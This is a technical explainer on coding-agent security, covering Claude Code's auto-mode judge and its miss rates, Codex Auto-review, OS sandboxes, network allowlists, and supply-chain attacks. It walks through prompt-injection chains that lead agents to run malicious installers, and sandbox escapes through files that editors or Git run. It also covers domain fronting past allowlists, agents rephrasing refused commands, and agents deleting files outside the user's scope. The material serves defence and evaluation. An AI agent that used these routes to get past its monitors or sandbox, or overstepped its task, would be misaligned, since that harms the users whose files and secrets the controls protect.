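Anthropic also tested the judge with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool output made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

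CLAUDE.md is a weak point in this separation because a stranger's repository can include one. Anthropic guards against a similar problem with settings by having the judge ignore auto mode rules stored in the project folder, since a repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

Each review has up to two stages. The model is told to block when in doubt and first gives a one-word answer. If that answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. A separate scanner checks tool output for injected instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the output.

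### The same installer, with and without a request

The KTH hook blocks the official Rust installer just as it blocks an attacker's script, but a language model judging the command can consider who asked for the download.

Auto mode blocks download-and-run commands by default, but Anthropic classes this as a soft block, which a user can lift by describing the exact action. General requests such as "clean up the repo" don't lift it. If a user asks Claude Code to install Rust with the official script, the judge can let the command through. If the user asks only for help with a project and the download command comes from its README, the block should remain.

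This separates what the user requested from what a stranger requested, but it doesn't establish whether a file is safe. An honest project's README can trigger the block, and a user can lift it by naming a malicious installer. Auto mode also lets the agent install packages declared in the project's own files, which the author of a malicious project writes.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts. But he doubts that any version of it could stop a malicious package if a project's instructions present installing it as a normal step before running the tests.

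### After a refusal

When the judge blocks a command, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and can look for a safer method. The user can review the refusal later and permit a retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the judge returns no usable answer, the command doesn't run.

In an unattended run, Claude Code has no user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run at either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked command doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Teams that relied on the earlier behavior need another way to stop a misbehaving agent.

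Ask rules still prompt a person for approval in auto mode. Auto mode also has a hard block on sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, which no request to the agent can lift.

### Anthropic's error rates

In March, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action that the judge blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it allows.

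| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

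None of the three sets measures download-and-run directly. The 52 real actions came from an agent that was trying to help, and an attacker would choose commands more carefully.

In later, more adversarial tests, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

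Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The judge can account for little of that result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent even with permission checks turned off.

### Two harmful commands in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 commands reach the judge and 2 of them are harmful. With a false-negative rate of 17 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, the expected results are:

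```
harmful commands stopped:     2 × 0.83  = 1.66
harmful commands missed:      2 × 0.17  = 0.34
harmless commands blocked:  998 × 0.004 = 3.99
```

At these average rates, if 6 of 3,000 commands were harmful, the judge would stop about 5 of them, miss 1 and block 12 harmless commands. About 70 percent of its refusals would be mistakes, even though it wrongly blocks only 1 harmless command in 250, because harmless commands far outnumber harmful ones.

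Per 1,000 commands, the first stage alone would miss fewer harmful ones (0.13 instead of 0.34) but would block about 85 harmless ones. The second stage makes the system bearable to use. After a wrong refusal, the agent usually has to make only one more attempt, whereas the user can lose files if a harmful command is missed.

A person who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would on average stop fewer than 1 of the 6. A careful person might stop all of them, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who actually reviews each command.

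The calculation treats each harmful command as a single attempt, but an agent under an attacker's influence may rephrase a refused command and try again. If the judge's errors were independent, three attempts would give the agent a 43 percent chance of getting at least one command through. The real chance is probably lower, because a model tends to make the same decision about similar commands.

### When the request leaves out the rules

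These rates also depend heavily on the task. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that made the goal clear but not which targets were permitted. Of the actions that reached auto mode's judge, it allowed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same requests in November to find out why (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well. The benchmark labels this out of scope, but the request doesn't mention who owns the files.

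The researchers recorded what the judges in three products decided. They then added a sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, and submitted the same actions again:

| Judge | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the rules were stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
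| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool output, so the first column mostly measures missing information. Each judge also reviewed only its own agent's actions, so the table is a poor way to rank the products. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut Claude Code's misses to 1 in 24, but only because it refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer.

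When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A team can get some of this benefit by naming the permitted folders, accounts and servers in its requests or in CLAUDE.md. But the researchers took these rules from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user's instructions will be less complete. They also tested only honest requests, so the improvement may not carry over to attacks.

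### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, and Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond it, such as making a network connection that the sandbox blocks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of those refusals.

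In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions that went too far and 99.3 percent of prompt injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. When the injection tests also included deleting and altering data, the rate was 90.2 percent. Anthropic used different tests, so the results can't establish which judge is better. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, which Anthropic commissioned, 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and 19.03 percent with full access. Part of the difference may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

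Unlike Claude Code's judge, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex can read tool output and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* page. This gives it more context but also lets an attacker's text reach it. PromptArmor's *Codex 'Auto-review' Agent Runs Malware* describes a demonstration where a user asked for help sorting reports on GitHub, one of which contained a hidden instruction. Codex asked to install a malicious package outside the sandbox, the reviewer approved, and the package's installation script ran with all the user's permissions. PromptArmor gives no success rate and doesn't call this a vulnerability, since OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes.

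Hiding tool output also leads to more misses. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested several models with a common procedure and found that, once the rules were stated, adding tool output cut misses from 9 to 2 percent. It helped most with commands that identified a job only by its number, because the owner's name appeared only in earlier output. Anthropic knowingly accepts more misses in return for better protection against injection.

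### Scripts the judge can't see into

Neither approach solves the problem of commands whose effects depend on a file's contents. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and recompiles the program. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" does, so in a malicious project the same command could delete the source code. Auto mode's instructions tell the judge to examine code that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but the judge's input may never include a script that came with the project.

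Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harmful behavior hidden in a project's tools, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7 percent of the harmful tasks ended in damage. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the judge, so the figure reflects its design more than Anthropic's current product.

Their alternative, Caper, runs the command before judging it, in a container with no network access. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and gives a short report to a model judge. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the container to its earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in judge, the share of tasks that ended in damage fell to 6.9 percent, and Caper blocked only 2 percent of the harmless versions.

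In the README attack, Caper would report that the setup script had tried to contact a server. But legitimate setup scripts contact servers too, and with the network off, the judge can't determine what the second script would have done. Malware can also avoid doing anything harmful when it detects a test environment.

### Delay and cost

A judge also adds delay and cost. The remote model in Li's benchmark added about six seconds per task and let through 6 of 90 attacks. Caper's judge typically took 3.2 seconds per command. Auto mode limits the delay by skipping reads and most edits and by keeping the first answer to one word. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and Team plans for the extra tokens. Customers who pay by usage still pay for separate reviews, although Anthropic is moving reviews onto its own servers, where they form part of the agent's normal requests.

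A team can reduce the number of reviews by allowing specific commands it runs often, but each such rule removes a check. OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to fit routine work before adding exceptions, and warns against broad rules for programs such as `python` and `curl`.

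## Sandboxes and network limits: Codex CLI, Claude Code and Cursor

A sandbox lets the agent run almost any command, while the operating system limits which files and network addresses the command can reach. This makes it less important to determine whether a command is safe before it runs, which command gates and model judges are designed to do.

According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* page, Codex works without interruption while a task stays inside the sandbox's limits, and asks for approval only when a command needs to go beyond them. Anthropic says sandbox limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

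### How Linux limits a process

Linux has several features that can restrict a process, and most sandboxes combine them.

A namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the network. This harmless command lists the network connections inside a new, empty namespace:

```
unshare --user --map-root-user --net ip link
```

Here `ip link` shows only `lo`, the device a computer uses to send messages to itself. Without the first part of the line, it would also show the computer's Wi-Fi or Ethernet connection. Any download tool started in this namespace would fail, whatever its name or options, because it would have no route to the internet.

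Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and sets which folders a command can see and change. Codex and Claude Code both use it on Linux. It needs extra setup on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where the default security policy stops it from creating the namespaces it needs.

Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files. The process gives the kernel, the core of the operating system, a list of the folders it needs and what it will do there. The kernel then blocks other access, and neither the process nor its children can undo the restriction.

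Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can block a whole type of request but can't easily filter requests by file, so it works best alongside Landlock or Bubblewrap.

Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor combines Landlock and seccomp itself because no existing open-source project could hide the files a user lists in `.cursorignore`. Cursor covers each of those files with a copy that sandboxed commands can't read. Finding all the files is the slowest part of starting the sandbox.

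### Setting up a sandbox in the right order

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, describe a compact sandbox that uses most of these features. They were training a model to use a shell by trial and error, so it had to run many commands that nobody had reviewed. Each command goes through these steps:

1. A text filter rejects recursive deletion and fork bombs, which are programs that copy themselves until the computer stalls. These could do damage even inside the sandbox.
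2. A launcher starts a new process in its own user and network namespaces. The user namespace allows an ordinary account to create the network one.
3. The new process gives up the ability to gain extra privileges.
4. It checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and installs the file rules.
5. It moves to the task's working folder and starts Bash with the model's command.
6. Outside the sandbox, a watchdog collects the output and ends the whole session if it runs too long. The limit in the experiments was 10 seconds.

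The third step has to come before the fourth because Linux lets an ordinary process install Landlock rules only after it has given up the ability to gain new privileges. Bash has to start after both steps so that the whole command runs under the restrictions.

Su and Wen state the intended result formally. Let *P* be the command and every process it starts, *W* the working folder, *R* a fixed set of system folders and *T* the time limit:

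```
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R
net(P)    = ∅
time(P)   ≤ T
```

The command can write only in *W*, read only in *W* and *R*, and make no outside connections. This is stricter than the defaults in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, which let commands read most of the user's files. Su and Wen could be strict because each training task came with its own small set of files, whereas a developer's tools often read settings and libraries from elsewhere on the computer.

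### macOS and Windows

On macOS, all three products use Seatbelt, which restricts a command and its child processes to what a written profile allows. Apple deprecated the tool for running commands this way in 2016, but Chrome and other major applications still depend on it. Betts and colleagues considered three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

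Windows has no close equivalent. Application control can stop unapproved programs from starting, but it doesn't limit what an approved program can reach. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so users who want a sandbox have to run Claude Code in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Cursor's Windows sandbox also uses WSL2, according to Betts and colleagues.

OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex on Windows. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why three existing features were unsuitable:

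- AppContainer is for applications that know in advance what they need to access.
- Windows Sandbox opens a separate, disposable desktop without the developer's own tools and files, and isn't available on Windows Home.
- Integrity labels would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the computer, not just Codex.

Wiesen's first version limited where commands could write but had only weak network protection. Without administrator rights, it couldn't add firewall rules, so it used environment variables to redirect programs' web traffic to a dead address. Many ordinary tools follow these variables, but malicious code can ignore them and connect directly.

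The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks that account's outgoing connections. An administrator must approve the setup. OpenAI still offers an "unelevated" mode as a fallback, so a team that depends on the network limit should check which mode its machines use.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container uses namespaces to give a group of programs their own files and network, but it shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the agent and the host.

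A container or virtual machine can cover more than a sandbox for individual commands. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, so its file-editing tools, its hooks and any local servers that supply extra tools run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine if all of these need to be behind the same boundary.

A container protects the host only as long as malicious code stays inside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page includes an example Codex container with its own firewall. The page warns that if Codex runs there with full access, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

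OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user has supplied, so it can install the project's dependencies. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a malicious package could still steal them during installation.

### What the three products allow by default

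The vendors' documentation from June to November 2026 gives these defaults for shell commands on the user's own computer:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user enables it | On where possible, in the recommended mode |
| Writable files | Project and temporary folders | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders |
| Readable secrets | Almost any file the user can read | Almost any file, including credentials | Most files, including SSH keys |
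| Network | None | No sites until someone approves them | Nearly 100 built-in entries, including GitHub, npm and PyPI |
| Who approves exceptions | The user, or Auto-review if enabled | The user, or the judge in auto mode | A model, or the user if the agent disagrees with a refusal |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox when it is turned on. All three products also protect certain files inside the project, such as Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) and the agent's settings.

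By default, Cursor allows network access to the sites on its built-in list, although a table in Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the network as "blocked by default". Users who write their own list of permitted sites get Cursor's list as well, unless they choose the "sandbox.json Only" mode. Cursor's first sandbox, described in Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, allowed no network access.

Cursor's reviewing model can open files on the user's computer, for example to read a script before allowing or blocking it. Like Codex's reviewer, it is therefore exposed to any instructions an attacker has hidden in what it reads.

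The biggest shared weakness is access to secrets. All three products let a sandboxed command read a developer's SSH keys unless the user changes the settings. In Codex, a permission profile can block reading by file name, as in this example from OpenAI:

```
[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

Commands can change the project but can't read matching environment files. Unlike a denylist of commands, this rule applies to any program that tries to open the files. Permission profiles were still in beta in July 2026.

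In October, Cursor added a setting that limits reading to the project and a few necessary system folders. Claude Code users can list files and environment variables to withhold from sandboxed commands, but the built-in Read tool runs outside the sandbox and needs a separate permission rule.

Claude Code can also mask a credential by giving the command a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real value in requests to approved sites. A malicious command can't copy the real credential, though it may still be able to misuse the account while it runs. On macOS, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them.

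### How many prompts a sandbox saves

Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms use the sandbox. They don't give the number of sessions or explain how they matched the two groups. People who use the sandbox may give their agents different work, so the sandbox may not account for the whole difference.

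Anthropic promises "drastically fewer permission prompts". OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review shows how rarely Codex needed an exception to its sandbox, but not how many prompts the same work would have caused without the sandbox.

The savings also depend on whether the agent understands the limits. In Cursor's early tests, agents often repeated a blocked command without requesting more access. Betts and colleagues changed the error message to name the restriction that blocked the command and, in some cases, suggest asking for permission. Agents then recovered much better. The same message could prompt an agent under an attacker's influence to request an exception, so the approval step is still needed.

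### One piped script under four settings

Suppose a README persuades an agent to pipe a script from an unknown website into a shell, and the command gate lets the command through. The attack has five steps:

1. The agent's shell starts a download tool and a second shell.
2. The download tool connects to the website.
3. The second shell runs the script that comes back.
4. The script searches for passwords and changes a startup file so that it will run again later.
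5. It sends the passwords to the attacker.

A sandbox can interrupt the attack at different steps, depending on its limits:

| Limits | Where the attack fails | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Anything the user could do |
| Files only | Step 4, when the script tries to change the startup file | Stolen passwords, altered project files |
| Files, and no network | Step 2 | None from this script, which never arrives |
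| Files, and a list of permitted sites | Step 2, if the website isn't on the list | None if the site is blocked, otherwise much the same as with file limits only |

The "files only" setting is easy to create by accident. If a Codex user turns on network access but not Codex's network proxy, commands can connect to any address. The file limits mainly restrict writing, so the script can read the user's keys and send them out.

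Network limits also depend on file limits. Claude Code users can turn off the file limits and keep the network ones, but Anthropic warns that a command could then edit a startup file or Claude Code's own settings to gain more access later.

Cutting off the network stops this script, but malicious code already in the project can still run. It can damage the project, or copy a password into a project file that someone later publishes. The agent may also ask to run the original download outside the sandbox. By default, Codex passes that request to the user, who may approve it out of habit.

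When a command requests a site that isn't on the permitted list, Claude Code normally asks the user. In auto mode, the agent names the sites a command needs, and the judge reviews them together with the command. If the judge approves, only that command can reach those sites. The `strictAllowlist` setting blocks every unlisted site without asking anyone.

### How a list of permitted sites works

On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a network namespace with no direct connection to the internet. Commands can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of the requested site against the list. Programs find the proxy through environment variables.

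Wiesen's first Windows sandbox relied on the same kind of variables, but a program that ignored them could still connect directly. Claude Code's sandbox blocks such direct connections, which also breaks some legitimate software. Most database programs, for example, don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even when their server is on the list.

The proxy also has to check which address a permitted name resolves to. An attacker might control a name that points to the developer's own computer, or to a cloud provider's internal address that serves credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to such local addresses. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI warns that an attacker may be able to change where the name points after the check.

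### Why permitted sites leave a way in

Attackers can publish on the package registries and code-hosting sites that developers need, and the network filter can't tell a trusted project from a malicious one on the same site. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, Cursor checks only the domain or IP address, not the rest of the URL. Allowing `github.com` therefore allows every public project there. A malicious package from an allowed registry can run its installation script inside the sandbox and read whatever the file limits allow.

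Attackers can also use permitted sites to send stolen data out. Anthropic warns about broad allowlist entries such as `github.com`, where an attacker can receive uploads through their own account. Cursor's default allowlist includes several cloud storage services, which have the same problem.

A program may even be able to reach a site that isn't on the list. Claude Code's proxy normally decides by the site name the program supplies, and doesn't look inside the encrypted connection. Because some large hosting networks serve many sites from the same addresses, a program can sometimes give the proxy the name of a permitted site and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. For teams that need stronger protection, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

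A company can reduce these risks by allowing package downloads only from its own server, stocked with versions it has reviewed. Someone has to maintain that server, and developers may have to wait for new packages. If that isn't practical, keeping secrets out of the sandbox limits what a malicious package can steal.

### Settings that remove the limits

Each product lets users turn off its protection. Codex's full-access option, also called `--yolo`, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Cursor's Run Everything mode does the same. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode leaves the sandbox on if it was already enabled, but by default the mode lets commands reach unlisted sites and lets the agent rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking.

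Limits can also disappear without anyone choosing such a mode. If Bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. Its users can prevent that, and stop the agent from rerunning commands outside the sandbox, with these settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Allow rules can let commands run outside the sandbox in Claude Code as well as in Codex. In Claude Code, a matching rule approves rerunning a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Claude Code also has a list of commands that always run outside the sandbox, which some developers need because Docker doesn't work inside it. A broad entry on that list lets the agent do anything the listed program can do, without the sandbox's limits.

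A stranger's project may contain its own sandbox settings. Cursor adds the sites permitted in a project's `sandbox.json` to the user's list, unless a team administrator has set a list. Claude Code lets a project loosen some limits but not turn off file isolation. If an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen it. OpenAI says its own engineers can use Codex only in the two sandboxed modes.

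### Programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox can work correctly and still fail to contain an attack if another program trusts the files the agent has written. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026), Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security reported seven flaws of this and related kinds in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

In several cases, the agent changed a file inside the project, which the sandbox allowed. A program outside the sandbox, such as a code editor's Python or Git extension, then read the file and ran the code it specified. This is normal behavior for these programs, since developers have long used project files to configure how an editor builds and tests software. The editor could not detect that an agent under an attacker's influence had written the instructions.

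The other cases had different causes. In one, Codex approved a Git command by name without checking its options. An Antigravity sandbox blocked only a list of dangerous operations, and the list was incomplete. In three of the products, agents could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and has wide access to the computer.

Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven flaws as fixed, including all those in Cursor and Codex. OpenAI paid a bounty for the Git flaw. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious project. Google hadn't patched either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The attacks do require that trust, but many developers routinely open unfamiliar projects.

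Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of activity, so it has an interest in showing that sandboxes aren't enough. But the vendors' fixes and Google's response confirm that the flaws were real. The research doesn't show how often attackers use them, or whether Claude Code, which wasn't among the four products, has similar flaws.

Vendors already try to protect project files that other programs run. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing files in the project folder such as editor settings, Git hooks and shell startup files. But a list of protected files can be incomplete, like any denylist. One of the Cursor flaws arose because its rules covered only the usual name for Git's data folder, and Git also accepts other names.

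Access to background services needs a separate limit. On Linux, programs often contact these services through Unix sockets, which connect processes on the same computer. Claude Code can block these sockets only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter. The filter is especially important in WSL2, where it can also stop a sandboxed command from starting Windows programs outside the sandbox.

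An agent in a container can still put the host at risk if the container shares the project folder with it. According to Docker's *Default security posture* page, its agent sandboxes share this folder by default, so the agent can change build scripts and Git hooks that the developer may later run on the host. Developers can review those files before running them, or run their builds and tests in the agent's container. They can also give the agent a separate copy of the project and bring back only reviewed changes.

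## Untrusted code that needs no suspicious command: Plugin4Shell and a clean-looking repository

The editor extensions in Pillar Security's research ran whatever code a project file specified. Coding agents do much the same when they install a plugin or run a project's tests. The command gate may receive only an ordinary command such as `go test`, or no command at all, because the download happens inside something the user has already approved. In September 2026, the security firm AIR reported a flaw of this kind in how four popular agents install plugins. In June, Mozilla's 0DIN security team had used a repository with no visible malware to make Claude Code run remote code.

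### What a pinned commit promises

A plugin is an add-on for a coding agent and can include skills, hooks and local servers that supply extra tools. Red Hat (2026) points out that all of these run without a sandbox and with the user's full permissions. Once the user agrees to the installation, a skill can call a command, and that command can call a script, without the user's consent to either.

A plugin marketplace is a catalog that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin, often from a Git repository that the plugin's author controls. If the catalog lists only the repository, the agent installs whatever code is there at the time. An author could pass a review with harmless code and replace it the next day, much as attackers could change the pages that ClawHub skills linked to.

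Commit pinning is meant to prevent this. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project, and Git identifies it by a 40-character hash that depends on the contents. A reviewer reads one commit, the marketplace records its hash, and every agent should then install that commit, whatever the author does later. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

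### The check that four agents left out

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that they received it.

A program can ask Git for a version by hash or by name, such as the name of a branch. A branch is a line of work that can move from one commit to another, and some hosts allow branch names that look exactly like a commit hash. If a branch name and a hash are identical, Git can use the branch. Someone who controls the plugin's repository can therefore supply different code while the agent reports that it installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a similar problem with a different name.

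Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the correct check. After fetching the plugin, the agent should look up which commit is actually in the folder, and stop if it isn't the pinned one. This harmless command prints the current commit's hash:

```
git rev-parse HEAD
```

The agent has to compare all 40 characters with the pin before it loads any of the plugin's files.

A marketplace can't make this check for its users, because each agent fetches the plugin itself. It could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes. But AIR notes that this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and wouldn't solve Gemini CLI's version of the problem. Anthropic says Claude Code can fetch plugins from a Git repository on any host, and also from ZIP archives, npm packages or the output of a command. A Git commit hash doesn't identify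 files from the non-Git sources, so they need separate checks.

### Why nobody had to click

sakis.tech's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A plugin could be harmless both when the user installed it and when the marketplace reviewed and pinned a later version. If its owner then exploited the flaw to swap in malicious code, the next automatic update would install it. The command gate had no command to check, because the agent's own software fetched the plugin without the model proposing one.

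The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account. AIR's earlier research suggests this is realistic. The firm reports finding 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that someone could hijack by taking over their repositories. AIR sells products that screen plugins, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the two vendors' fixes support its account of the flaw. Nobody had reported an actual attack by September 21, according to sakis.tech.

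The vendors responded very differently:

| Agent | Fix | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on June 17 |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no fix in the change log on September 27 |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

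Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 don't mention the fix, so a team that reads the notes to decide whether to update could easily have skipped that version. OpenAI's notes include the line "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" (SHA is the family of hash functions that Git uses).

GitHub replied that its site already blocks the misleading branch names. That protects Copilot users whose plugins are on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Until the agent checks the commit itself, its users can avoid those hosts and turn off automatic plugin updates where the product allows it. A manual update would still be vulnerable, but an attacker would have to wait for someone to start it.

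As with packages, a pin doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November 2026, an attacker published a malicious Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. The extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a tunnel to the attacker.

### A clean repository and a planned error

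0DIN's demonstration used an ordinary request. A developer asks Claude Code to set up a Python project from GitHub. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* and Open Source For You describe what followed:

1. Claude Code read the project's normal-looking instructions and installed the packages it required.
2. One package was designed to fail when used. Its error message recommended an initialization command.
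3. Claude Code ran the recommended command.
4. The command looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names and addresses. It decoded the text and ran it in a shell.
5. The decoded text opened a reverse shell to a computer under the attacker's control.

The repository was clean only in the sense that it didn't contain the final command. A scanner that read just the repository's files had little to find, and the attacker could change the command at any time by editing the DNS record. But some code in the chain had to fetch the text from that record and run it as a command. Few legitimate packages have a reason to do that, so a reviewer who read the installed package closely might have noticed it.

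The command gate had much less evidence, because neither command it received contained a web address, a download tool or a pipe into a shell. If Claude Code asks before each command, the user sees a plausible initialization step, probably just after an error that the step is supposed to fix. With permission checks turned off, the user isn't asked. In auto mode, the judge doesn't see the error message, and initializing a project fits a request to set it up. A sandbox without network access would have blocked the connection back to the attacker under any of these permission settings.

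The demonstration shows that the chain can work, but not how often Claude Code would complete it. Tom's Hardware writes that almost every coding agent is susceptible. Nothing in the chain depends on a feature unique to Claude Code, but agents differ in how readily they follow suggestions. The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests always refused installations suggested by an error message, but 0DIN's message was a request to finish setting up a package the agent had already installed, which may have seemed less suspicious.

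Criminals use similar methods. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that targeted developers with malicious repositories. The repositories could start the attack in several ways, all of which fetched JavaScript from the attackers at runtime and executed it on the developer's machine. Microsoft began with repositories involved in compromises and found more by looking for similar names and code.

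### What `go test` approves

Developers run tests constantly, so many of them let the agent do it without asking. Suppose a project written in Go contains this file, `notes_test.go`:

```
package notes

import (
    "os"
    "testing"
)

func TestHello(t *testing.T) {
    os.WriteFile("hello.txt", []byte("hello"), 0644)
}
```

The command that runs it is short:

```
go test
```

Go compiles the file and runs the function `TestHello`, which creates `hello.txt`. Go then reports that the test passed. The function could instead have contacted a server or started another program, and the command would have been the same.

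Trail of Bits' attack on an agent that approved Go's test command needed an unusual option, which a stricter gate could have refused. Here the command has no options, and a perfect parser would find nothing wrong with it.

Build commands have the same property. `make` runs the commands in a project's Makefile, and `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's `package.json` defines. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a worm that replaced a project's test script with a command that started the malware, so it ran whenever a developer or an automated test server tested the project. The worm also added a task that ran as soon as someone opened the folder in VS Code.

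An allow rule for tests therefore covers files that don't exist yet. A developer might inspect a project on Monday, allow `go test`, and download a colleague's changes on Tuesday. The rule still matches, though the command now runs different code. A gate could hash all the files involved and require approval again when one changed, but a coding agent edits those files all day, so the developer would have to approve almost every test run. The other defenses check what enters the project or limit what its code can do.

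### Hashes and lock files

Verifying the commit would have stopped Plugin4Shell, because the attack depended on the agent installing something other than the pinned code. It would not have helped in 0DIN's demonstration, where Claude Code received exactly the files the repository's author had published.

A lock file does a similar job for a project's dependencies. It records the exact version of each package and usually a hash of its contents, including packages that other packages bring with them. In a JavaScript project, this command installs only what the lock file lists:

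```
npm ci
```

If the lock file doesn't match the project's list of dependencies, `npm ci` stops with an error, while plain `npm install` may update the lock file instead.

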